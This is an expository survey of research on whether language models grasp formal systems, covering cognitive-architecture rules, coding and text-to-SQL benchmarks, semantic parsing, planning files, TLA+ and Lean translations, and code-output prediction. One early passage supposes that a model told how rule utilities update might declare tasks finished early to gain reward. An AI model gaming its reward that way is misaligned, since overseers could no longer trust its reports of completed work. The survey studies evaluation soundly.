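The comparison condition makes it doubtful that the tasks required any grasp of the rule system. When GPT-4 chose every action itself, without production rules, the robot completed 44 of the 45 tasks. Its one failure came from treating a mug as a cup. Knowing about kitchens was evidently enough to do the tasks. The rules did reduce computation, since finding an object took about 900 tokens on average with them and 55,000 without.

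The architecture learns to choose between these rules by updating each rule's utility, a number that rises when the rule leads quickly to the end of a task. Rules with higher utilities fire more often. Zhu and Simmons also did not tell GPT-4 how the system updates utilities, so that it would have no incentive to declare tasks finished early. GPT-4's rules still worked, and the updates compensated for some of the bad ones.

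GPT-4 misread the goal of one task and still passed every test. Zhu and Simmons counted an object as found when it was in the robot's field of view. GPT-4 had to infer the goal from the task's name, and concluded that the robot must have the object in its gripper. A robot that holds an object has also found it by the looser standard, so the tests could not detect the misreading. The difference would matter if someone asked the robot to find a hot pan without picking it up.

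### The water jug problem

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, ran a larger experiment with Soar itself. They used the water jug problem, where the task is, for example, to measure exactly one litre using a three-litre jug, a five-litre jug and unlimited water. The shortest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one, which leaves one litre in the small jug.

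The water-jug puzzle is a very familiar Soar problem. The main worked example in Soar's tutorial uses the same jug sizes and target, in gallons, and includes the rules for proposing each move. Part V returns to the puzzle to teach planning. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) takes its definition of the puzzle's states and operators from a 1983 publication. Better strategies are also public. *water-jug*, a Soar program in an online code archive, can optionally record the last operator, which greatly reduces the search, according to its comments.

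Yuan and colleagues made 100 versions of the puzzle with different jug sizes and targets, 20 of them with three jugs. A generator model receives the puzzle, passages from Soar's documentation, and a complete set of working rules for the water jug problem. Soar runs the rules the generator writes. A critic model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the best rules so far go back into the prompt as examples. A set of rules succeeds if it reaches the target within 500,000 decision cycles, where a cycle is one round of proposing, selecting and applying an operator.

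The table gives the number of puzzles solved, worked out from the published percentages.

| Source of the rules | Easy (25) | Medium (25) | Hard (30) | Three jugs (20) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 25 | 25 | 14 | 20 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 19 | 19 | 6 | 11 | 55 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 21 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 70 (published total: 66) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full system | 24 | 23 | 23 | 16 | 86 |
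| Qwen-Max, full system | 24 | 23 | 26 | 18 | 91 |

Without an example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max solved none of the 100 puzzles. This result isn't decisive, because the puzzles are so alike that one recurring syntax error could have spoiled every attempt.

The hand-written rules in the top row are the same rules that the models received as their example. A model that copied them and changed only the jug sizes and the target would have scored about 84. Both models scored lower than this with the example but no feedback. With the full system, one model beat copying by two puzzles and the other by seven. The whole gain came from the hard puzzles. On the other 70, where copying never fails, the full system failed on seven with Gemini and five with Qwen.

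On the hard puzzles, the hand-written rules ran out of time, but they weren't exactly wrong. They search among the legal moves with little guidance, and since it is always possible to empty the jugs and start again, the search should eventually find a solution.

Speed is better evidence that the system did more than copy. The rules from the full system took 15.8 cycles on average with Qwen, or 1.98 times the minimum, and 1.76 times the minimum with Gemini. The hand-written rules took about 27,000 cycles. When Yuan and colleagues removed the critic, the success rate fell by 23 points and the average number of cycles rose to thousands of times the minimum. Removing the growing store of examples slowed the rules about as much, and removing the documentation slowed them even more. The comparison isn't clean, because the full system's speed figures are for Qwen, while the reduced versions are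 listed as using a Gemini model. Still, the efficient rules seem to have depended on the documentation as well as on the loop of running, criticising and selecting. The two strategies that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail came from the loop's seventeenth and ninth rounds.

The models still had to suggest something worth selecting, because random edits to Soar code would almost never produce a useful strategy. But the suggestions may have drawn more on knowledge of puzzles than on knowledge of Soar, since a strategy such as avoiding positions already visited is useful in any programming language.

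Putting that advice into Soar requires a lasting record of visited positions, which is the kitchen problem again. In one of the published rule sets, the recording rule correctly tests the selected operator, so the record persists. But two of the comments that the model wrote beside the rule are wrong. In one, it explains a plus sign as marking the position as visited "in this cycle". In Soar, the sign is a kind of preference and has nothing to do with cycles. In the other, it describes the rule as recording the new position. Soar fires all newly matching rules together, so the recording rule first fires at the same time as the rule that moves the water. It therefore records the position that the system is about to leave.

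The other published set contains a rule meant to stop Soar from emptying a jug that is already empty. As printed, the rule rejects emptying a jug whenever any jug is empty, without checking that it is the same one. The only printed rule that proposes emptying already requires the jug to contain water, so the intended case never arises, and the rejection can apply only when the other jug is empty. The rejection also comes too late, because the rule tests for an operator that Soar has already selected. The set solved its puzzle in an average of 13 cycles, against a minimum of 11.

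Yuan and colleagues say it is still an open question how deeply the models comprehend Soar's principles. The models' success rate doesn't settle this, because plain copying would have come within a few points of it. The speed results rule out plain copying, but they don't rule out a model that knows some puzzle strategies, imitates the form of Soar rules and keeps whatever works.

### Rules from interviews with drivers

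In *NL2CA*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) took the content of their rules from interviews with 34 drivers. The drivers explained the decisions they had made in three virtual-reality scenes: a motorway where another car cuts in, a right turn with a pedestrian crossing, and a lane change with interference. Language models turned the explanations into formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds over time, and then into production rules for a Python version of ACT-R.

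Deng and colleagues called a rule viable if the software could parse it, it didn't duplicate an earlier rule, and it contained no undefined terms. Most of the rules passed, but so would most rules from a model that had only learned to rewrite sentences like "when the car ahead slows down, I brake" in IF-THEN form. The criteria don't test whether a rule is sensible, so a rule that told the driver to accelerate towards a pedestrian would also be viable.

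Driving is a more demanding test, but Deng and colleagues did not test the rules alone. They first used reinforcement learning to adjust each rule's utility, giving a reward whenever the rule led to the decision the human driver had made. After this training, the automatically built models had an average success rate of 78.6%, compared with 65.3% for a model that experts designed by hand. The training was partly meant to correct remaining errors in the rules, so the 78.6% reflects both the rules and the training.

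The content of the rules did matter. In another version, the language model used its background knowledge to fill in details that the drivers had left out, and the results were worse. With the same training, this version had success rates of 12%, 77% and 64% in the three scenes, compared with 59%, 86% and 91% for the rules taken literally from the interviews with the drivers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the added conditions made the rules too narrow.

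The method also rests on a shaky reading of production rules. Deng and colleagues translate the formula G(a → b), "whenever a holds, b holds as well", into "IF a THEN b", and treat the two as the same logic. But when several rules match, their own architecture picks one at random, favoring those with higher utility. A rule can therefore match without firing, as Rule A did in the first cycle of the postage example, and then a holds but b may not. The driving results don't reveal this difference, so people can also build working systems on a doubtful account of the principles.

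### When the tests themselves are faulty

Software engineering has far larger collections of tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published this collection in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

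One problem is that many tests reject correct work. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, when the best model was failing on 19%. Some tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and others checked for behaviour missing from the task description.

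The other reason is memorisation. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

Together, these two faults can make a pass evidence of memorisation rather than understanding. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions. A programmer who understands the problem perfectly will probably choose another name and fail, while one who remembers the original fix will pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

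Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI at first recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Many of the tests were again too strict. But for 9.4% of the tasks, the fault that human reviewers named most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The tests of Rule K had this fault, and even a model checker, which examines every state a design can reach, will pass a property that is too weak to be useful.

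### The case for counting success

A defender of functional success can reply that these are complaints about bad tests. Many misreadings of the system would still let a model pass any one test, but a model that writes working rules for hundreds of different jobs must have most of the system right, because a serious misreading would eventually cause a failure. Employers judge programmers similarly. Moreover, on Hills's account, understanding consists of abilities, which people demonstrate by using them successfully.

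This is a good reply, and it gets stronger as the tasks get more varied. A model can't memorise every program that users might ask for, and memory explains even less when a coding agent gets programs to work in a language it has hardly seen.

But it matters how the tests vary. If a program passes 300 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of cases of the same kind. Rule K would pass 300 tests that were all walks to the kitchen, and that conclusion would be true for such walks, but it fails on every walk that ends anywhere else. The 100 water jug puzzles vary in the size of the jugs and sometimes in their number, but the moves are always filling, emptying and pouring. Someone who didn't know that Soar retracts facts could adapt the tutorial's rules to every one of these puzzles.

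A more informative set would pair tasks that need opposite treatment. One task might ask for a record that the robot has visited the kitchen, which must persist after the robot leaves, and the other for a warning light that is on only while the robot is in the kitchen. A model that uses a Soar operator for everything will leave the light on unless it writes another operator to turn it off, and a model that never uses operators will lose the record. A model that chose at random would get both tasks right a quarter of the time, and would get ten such pairs right about once in a million attempts. A model might still succeed by relying on the wording, using an operator for "has visited" but not for "is in". Changing the wording would test for that, although many human Soar programmers probably use the same rule of thumb.

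## Checking translations from natural language into formal languages

Rule K was a valid rule but a wrong translation of what its programmer wanted. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence or description into a formal expression with an exact meaning. The driving study NL2CA used it to turn interviews into temporal logic. Much of the research concerns database queries, which are a clear example of why translations are difficult to grade.

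### Four ways to grade a query

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a table lists people's names and their ages in whole years, and someone asks, "Who is at least 34?" A correct translation, which will serve as the reference, is

SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34

One model writes the same query with "age > 34". If the table contains only Alice, who is 41, and Bob, who is 29, both this query and the reference return only Alice. If the table also includes Carol, who is 34, the reference returns Alice and Carol, but the model's query still returns only Alice. Another model writes "age > 33". Its text differs from the reference just as much, but it returns the same people from every table because ages are whole numbers.

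| Grade | "age > 34" (wrong) | "age > 33" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Same text as the reference | fails | fails |
| Same result on one database | passes, if nobody is 34 | passes |
| Same result on many databases | fails, if somebody in one of them is 34 | passes |
| Proved equivalent to the reference | fails | passes |

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, use a similar example and arrange the grades by strictness:

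same text ⇒ same meaning ⇒ same results on many databases ⇒ same results on one database

A query that passes one of these grades also passes every grade to the right of it. Testers want to know whether a query means the same as the reference query, but no algorithm can decide this for all SQL queries. Zhong and colleagues approximated the check by comparing query results on many databases. They made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing >= with >, and kept random databases on which the changed queries gave different results from the reference. A single database exposed about 95% of the changed queries, and 1,000 random databases exposed more than 99%.

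*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) came closer to proving that two queries are equivalent. It turns both queries into logical constraints and searches for a database, with up to five rows per table, on which their results differ. The researchers applied it to ten systems on the 1,533 questions of the BIRD collection, whose official grade uses one database. The systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. When the researchers also tried each counterexample on the other systems, the official leader dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and fell from first place to fourth.

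However, in a sample of 50 differences from the leading system, only 26% came from a wrong answer by the model. Another 10% came from an ambiguous question, and in most of the others the reference query was wrong. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The human annotator wrote the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, evidently to exclude both values. SQL treats `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only `'-'`. The annotator misunderstood the semantics of SQL, and all ten systems wrote something different.

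*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports annotation errors in 52.8% of 498 examples from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, and in 62.8% of 121 examples from a newer collection. If the reference query is wrong, proving that a model's query is equivalent to it does not show that the model translated the question correctly.

### Recombining known parts

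A model can also translate correctly because it has seen nearly the same sentence before. Tests of recombination try to rule this out by withholding certain combinations from the training data. Lake and Baroni introduced the best-known of these tests, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). The learner turns commands into sequences of actions, so "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times.

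Scores depend on how the experimenter divides the commands between training and testing. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) describes one division in which the training commands include "jump" only on its own but the other verbs in all their combinations, and the test commands are the combinations with "jump". Another division tests the network on longer action sequences than it was trained on. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the first networks tested scored almost perfectly when the division was random and very poorly on both of these.

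COGS and CFQ extended the idea to semantic parsing. COGS pairs English sentences with logical formulas, and CFQ pairs questions with database queries. Each word and relation in CFQ is about as common in testing as in training, but the combinations differ as much as possible. Early Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 96–99% on familiar combinations in COGS but 16–35% on new ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). Accuracy on CFQ also dropped sharply.

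Larger models and better prompts improved these results. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gave a large model eight examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and fourteen of how to translate commands into actions. Given "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model breaks up the command, then translates "look right", "look around right" and so on, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues report in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) that this method reached 99.7% on SCAN. They added a grammatical analysis of each sentence and an automatic choice of relevant examples, and reached 95% on CFQ and 99.2% on COGS.

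These scores show that language models can recombine known parts. But people designed the steps for breaking up the sentences, and the original tests were meant to find out whether a learner would discover such steps by itself. A large language model has also read "jump" in many English sentences, so the experimenter no longer controls which combinations are new to it. COGS is also less demanding than its score suggests. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that only three of the 21 COGS categories test new sentence structures, while the rest put new words into familiar ones. A successor, SLOG, adds 17 categories that test new structures.

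Smaller models still struggle when they have to learn the task from training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Depending on the model and training method, accuracy was 81–84% on COGS and 79–84% on CFQ, but only 12–23% on SCAN's longer sequences. Models trained to imitate correct answers often erred by reproducing common patterns from the training data. Rewarding correct final answers helped but didn't solve the problem with longer sequences. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. *CompoST* (2025) says that models consistently have difficulty with new combinations across architectures, but the failures it cites there come from even older networks.

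### Sentence meanings drawn as graphs

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a formalism that represents the meaning of a whole sentence as a graph. The points are events and the things involved in them, and labelled links show who did what to whom. "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine" have the same graph.

In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to produce Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs for 30 sentences, ten of them from websites published that year. GPT-4's output always had the basic form of an AMR graph, but it identified the main event in only 40% of the sentences, and an expert found none of the graphs acceptable overall. When given five worked examples, GPT-4 identified the main event in 70% of the sentences, and the expert accepted three of the 30 graphs.

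Many of the graphs also broke the rules of the formalism so badly that Smatch, the standard program for scoring them, could not run. On the new web sentences, GPT-4 scored 0.26 out of 1 without repairs and 0.47 after people repaired the form by hand. The repairs closed less than half of the gap between GPT-4 and a specialised parser, which scored 0.79.

Ettinger and colleagues asked the models to describe the same structure in plain English, to find out whether the remaining errors came from unfamiliarity with AMR. The models made similar mistakes. Given "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows", GPT-4 found two separate events in both formats, although he woke to both the house and the darkness. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble analysing the sentences themselves. This is plausible, but the plain-English questions still used grammatical terms such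 as "predicate" and "modifier", which a model might misapply to a sentence it had read correctly.

Later work used Smatch instead of an expert's judgement. In *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025), a LLaMA-3.2 model with additional training on AMR scored 0.804, close to specialised parsers. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) gives 0.845 for the best specialised parser, and reports that two general models without such training, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, did so badly that it excluded them from the rest of the study. Since training on examples makes so much difference, many of the earlier errors probably came from unfamiliarity with AMR's conventions. These results don't show how the strongest commercial models would do under an expert's review.

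### Planning problems

In planning, a language model can write the problem in a formal language, usually PDDL, and leave a conventional program to solve it. A domain file defines the possible actions, such as picking up a block, and a problem file gives the starting arrangement and the goal. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave models a domain file and an English description of the problem, and asked them to write the problem file.

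Earlier studies often counted a problem file as correct if a planner could solve it, but a solvable file can still misstate the task. For example, if the description asks for a tower of blocks to be turned upside down and the model's goal repeats the starting arrangement, a plan with no actions solves the file.

Zuo and colleagues instead tested whether the model's file was equivalent to a reference. Their algorithm first adds to each goal whatever must also be true when the goal is reached. For example, if there are only two blocks and the first must be on the second, nothing can be on top of the first, so the algorithm adds that fact if the file omits it. It then looks for a one-to-one matching of the objects that makes the two problems identical.

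Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% matched the description. The highest match rate was 34.2%, from a Gemma model with additional training.

Part of this gap came from the models adding unnecessary types rather than misreading descriptions. Many published PDDL files declare a type for each object, such as "block" or "room". The files for two of the three domains in the test had no types, and the models could see this in the prompt, but they kept adding them. When Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, accuracy rose considerably. The models had followed a prior about how such files usually look instead of the definition they were given. GPT-4o is now an old model, but testers can still look for this mistake by slightly changing a familiar domain file.

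### Models of real computer systems

TLA+ is a language for describing how a system may behave over time. Engineers use it with a model checker to find design errors. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe eleven real systems in TLA+. The models worked mainly from each system's code, along with written instructions on which actions to include, so a failure is less likely to come from misreading English.

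Each description received four separate scores. Syntax measures whether the description is valid TLA+, and runtime is the share of its actions that the model checker can execute without errors. Conformance is the share of the real program's logged actions that the description can reproduce. The fourth score is the share of required properties that hold, such as that two processes never hold the same lock at once. The table gives the best of five attempts for a simple lock and for Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement.

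| System | Language model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lock | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple lock | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Etcd Raft | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 25% | 7.7% | 69.2% |
| Etcd Raft | GPT-5 | 47.9% | – | – | – |

Claude's description of Raft satisfied most of the required properties but reproduced hardly any of the program's actions. A description can satisfy a property by leaving out behavior. For example, if no process ever obtains a lock, two processes never hold it at once. A tester who checked only the properties would greatly overrate the description.

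Claude's conformance on Raft doubled to 15.4% with a second method, which translated the code statement by statement. Cheng and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes imitated classic TLA+ examples and left out details specific to the given system.

The TLA+ descriptions violated 8.3% of the properties requiring that something bad never happens, but 41.9% of those requiring that something good eventually happens. A TLA+ description allows a system to stand still forever unless the writer adds a fairness assumption, which requires that certain possible steps eventually occur. Missing or wrong fairness assumptions were a significant cause of the failures. Someone used to ordinary programs, which keep running by themselves, could easily forget to add one.

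All the models in this test date from 2025. A correct description may use different names from those in the program, so grading also required a language model to match them. Because of this difficulty, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) graded TLA+ by behaviour in *ALIAS*.

### Formal statements of theorems

A proof assistant such as Lean can check that a statement is well formed and that a proof establishes it, but it can't check that the statement is the one somebody intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. This means that there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Swapping the two quantifiers gives "for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of any function because x can be y. Another translation is false because it omits the condition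 that K is not empty. The English sentence also omits this condition, since mathematicians take it for granted, so the more literal translation is wrong.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if Lean could compile it and two language models each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. On a separate sample, this criterion agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

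An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% met the criterion. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures were real errors. One error was in translating the theorem that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions of the agent's version but doesn't contain the identity. The agent had copied the English faithfully but overlooked this convention. One of the three human reviewers gave the translation full marks.

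With access to Lean's error messages, the agent produced more accepted translations, but also more that compiled and failed the criterion. Without any tools, 54 of GPT-5.2's translations compiled and 45 were accepted, leaving 9 that compiled but failed. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 were accepted, leaving 76. Error messages help a model get a statement to compile, but some repairs change the statement's meaning.

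Newer models did much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. A review of the 54 rejected translations found only 4 real errors and attributed 32 rejections to the judge, 11 to defective or ambiguous statements, and 7 to either the judge or the statement. The review may have missed a few errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 carried out its first stage, partly on its own translations. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen the statements in training.

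Zhang and colleagues explain why rejections become less informative as models improve. Suppose a fraction e of the translations that compile are wrong. The judge rejects a fraction f of the correct ones and accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If f and m are both 10%, this share is 79% for a system that is wrong 30% of the time, but 8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The SQL results fit this pattern. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference, and Klopfenstein and colleagues found that the reference was wrong on 31 of them.

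### Finding the cause of a gap

When a translation is well formed but has the wrong meaning, and the grader is not at fault, the model may not know the formal system, it may have misread the sentence, or the sentence may be ambiguous. The agent's mistake about matrix inverses is an example of the first, and GPT-4's use of two events for the sentence about waking seems to be an example of the second. An example of the third is a BIRD question that asks how many male patients had tests in certain years and met some further conditions. The reference query counts examinations and the model's query counts patients, and Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both reasonable.

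A tester can separate these causes by changing the request. Suppose someone asks a model for a toy-system rule that flags every order without a receipt, and the model writes: IF order and no receipt, THEN add "flagged". Step 4 will withdraw the flag as soon as a clerk enters a receipt. The rule is right if the shop wants a list of orders that still lack receipts, but wrong if it wants a permanent record of orders whose receipts came late.

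The tester can then state that the flag must stay after the receipt arrives. If the model now adds the odd-looking rule IF flagged, THEN add "flagged", it probably took the first request in the other sense. If it writes the original rule again, the tester can ask in plain English whether the shop wants the flag to remain once there is a receipt. If the model answers "no", it has misread the request. If it answers "yes" but still offers the same rule, it has understood the request, and the likely fault is that it doesn't know the rule for withdrawing facts or failed to apply it.

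## Asking the model what a program does

Asking a model about a finished program avoids many of the difficulties of grading translations. Nobody has to decide what an English sentence meant, and running the program gives the right answer for any one input. If the model isn't allowed to run code, it also can't find the answer by trial and error. Researchers have asked language models three kinds of question about programs in familiar languages such as Python and C: what a program will output, whether two programs always give the same output, and which line of a program is faulty. The first is about a single run, the second is about every possible input, and answering the third also requires knowing what the program was meant to do.

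### Predicting an output

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, collected 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input, and asked models for the output. They had a language model write the functions, then discarded any that needed serious arithmetic. One of the functions does this:

```
string_x = string.rstrip("a")
string = string_x.rstrip("e")
return string
```

The command `rstrip` removes every copy of a given letter from the right-hand end of a text. If the input is "xxxxaaee", the first line, which removes a's, changes nothing because the text ends in "e". The second line removes both e's, so the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be right if the two lines ran in the opposite order. But when Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the output "xxxxaa" and asked for an input that produces it, it correctly answered "xxxxaae".

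GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned in writing first. Skill at writing code was a poor guide to these scores. WizardCoder, a version of Code Llama with further training, solved 73.2% of the short programming tasks in the HumanEval test, against 53.7% for Code Llama, but was no better at predicting outputs.

A model can also get better at predicting what programs do without getting better at repairing them. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Meta trained a small model on step-by-step records of Python programs running. The model's score on CRUXEval, which tests such predictions, rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its success rate at repairing real software in SWE-bench Verified stayed at about 18%.

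The best models now get almost every item in CRUXEval right. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether they still do when the items change slightly. For each of 684 functions, they made ten new inputs by altering the original. In a separate experiment, they kept the inputs and restructured the code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. The last row of the table is for a small open model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

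| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Functions right on every input | Restructured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 64.9% | 62.9% | 29.7% | 61.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are indistinguishable on the original items, but only Gemini keeps its score when the items change. The DeepSeek model is much less accurate than either, though its accuracy is fairly stable.

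GPT-5.2 also lost 23 points on the original items when Spiess and colleagues changed only the prompt, adding instructions to keep track of data types and consider possible errors. Its 99% score therefore seems to depend on the exact published question. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.2 may have memorised many of the answers, in which case the scores of 76% to 80% are better estimates of its ability. Spiess and colleagues ran the commercial models at their default settings, which may have allowed different amounts of reasoning. That could explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than the others on changed items, but not why it did so well on the originals.

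GPT-5.2's errors must have clustered in particular functions. If it had an independent 20% chance of error on each new input, it would be right on all ten inputs for only about one function in ten, but it was right on all ten for more than half of the functions.

The wording of the question mattered even more for new inputs that made a function crash. The original prompt asks for an output and doesn't mention crashes, and GPT-5.2 named the right error in only 15% of cases. It did so in 81% when the prompt told it to report errors and gave an example. Most of its failures under the original prompt evidently happened because the question seemed to ask only for an output.

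### Questions a model can answer without all the code

A model that recognises a function as a sorting routine can predict its output without following the individual lines. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, designed a test called SemTrace to prevent this. Each function fills a list by adding random numbers to its input, in a random order:

```
arr[0] = x - 43
arr[2] = x - 65
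arr[1] = x + 88
arr[3] = x - 74
```

If x is 81, the list is [38, 169, 16, 7]. General knowledge about programs doesn't help a model work out these numbers, and a model that ignored a line would have a 1 in 200 chance of guessing that line's result.

Štorek and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether other tests permit shortcuts. They delete lines from a program, ask the same question, and still count the original output as the right answer. If R(C) is a model's accuracy on the complete program C and R(C′) its accuracy on a shortened version C′, the test's sensitivity is the average, over all the shortened versions, of

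(R(C) − R(C′)) ÷ R(C)

A value near 1 means the model needs the missing lines, and a value near 0 means it hardly uses them. On CRUXEval, removing one line lowered the Python interpreter's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Language models lost only about 60% of their accuracy at predicting outputs when half the lines were missing.

Deleting lines shows that a model can often guess a CRUXEval answer from part of the code, but not that it guesses when the program is complete. A programmer who sees a function with a missing line can often work out what the line did, which takes some understanding of the rest. An interpreter can't do this, so it is an odd standard for judging how well a model reads code.

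Štorek and colleagues then hid each function among up to 80 unrelated ones, about 16,000 tokens of code. The larger models could still copy the function out with over 95% accuracy wherever it was, but their ability to predict its output depended heavily on its position. When the function was near the middle, the median loss of accuracy reached 53% on CRUXEval and 93% on SemTrace. GPT-4.1 still scored almost perfectly on SemTrace, but it lost up to 31 points when the function was near the middle and the numbers had four digits. Štorek and colleagues conclude that it had memorised the answers to small sums.

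SemTrace closes off most shortcuts, but it requires only a small part of Python, the rules for addition and assignment. When given the function alone, GPT-4.1 scored 100% and DeepSeek Coder V2 scored 96%, so both could apply those rules. In long prompts, the models could still find and copy the lines they needed but failed to use them correctly. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, and current ones may handle long prompts better.

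### Deciding whether two programs always agree

In Python, `a > b` and `b < a` give the same answer for any two numbers. The expressions `a > b` and `a < b` look more alike, but they give different answers whenever the numbers differ. A model that compares expressions by how they look will get pairs like these wrong.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, built the SeqCoBench collection by editing short Python functions. Some edits preserve behaviour, such as swapping the two sides of a comparison and reversing its operator, while others change it, such as replacing "and" with "or". They compared language models with older programs that only measure how similar two texts are. They scored each method by average precision, which is high when the method ranks equivalent pairs above the rest. A random ranking would score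 about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs in the test set.

The best text-matching program, which counts shared runs of characters, scored 55.3%. Seven of the eight prompted language models scored lower, between 33.9% and 50.8%. The exception was the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, which scored 70.9%, although the 34-billion version scored only 46.6%. Most of these models therefore showed no sign of understanding what the edits did.

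The models tested were small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the result has not lasted. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) gave 500 of the pairs to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which judged 97% correctly.

*EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses more demanding changes. It has 2,400 pairs of programs written in Python, C, CUDA (a language for graphics chips) or x86-64 assembly (which is close to what the processor runs). Each of its six categories has 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs, so guessing scores 50%.

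| Category | How the programs in a pair may differ | Average of 19 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | One lacks some code, which may or may not matter | 49.0% | 76.2% |
| CUDA | Reorganised to run faster | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| x86-64 assembly | Rewritten with more efficient instructions | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Python, algorithm and names | Different method and renamed variables | 68.5% | 88.5% |
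| Python, algorithm | Different method for the same contest problem | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Python, names | Renamed variables | 78.1% | 96.5% |

A reader has to know how C stores data to see that the programs in one of the C pairs are not equivalent. The first program sets a variable to 1 only if that variable has the same address in memory as the first item of an array. The variable and the array are stored separately, so this never happens. In the second program the condition is "true", so the variable becomes 1.

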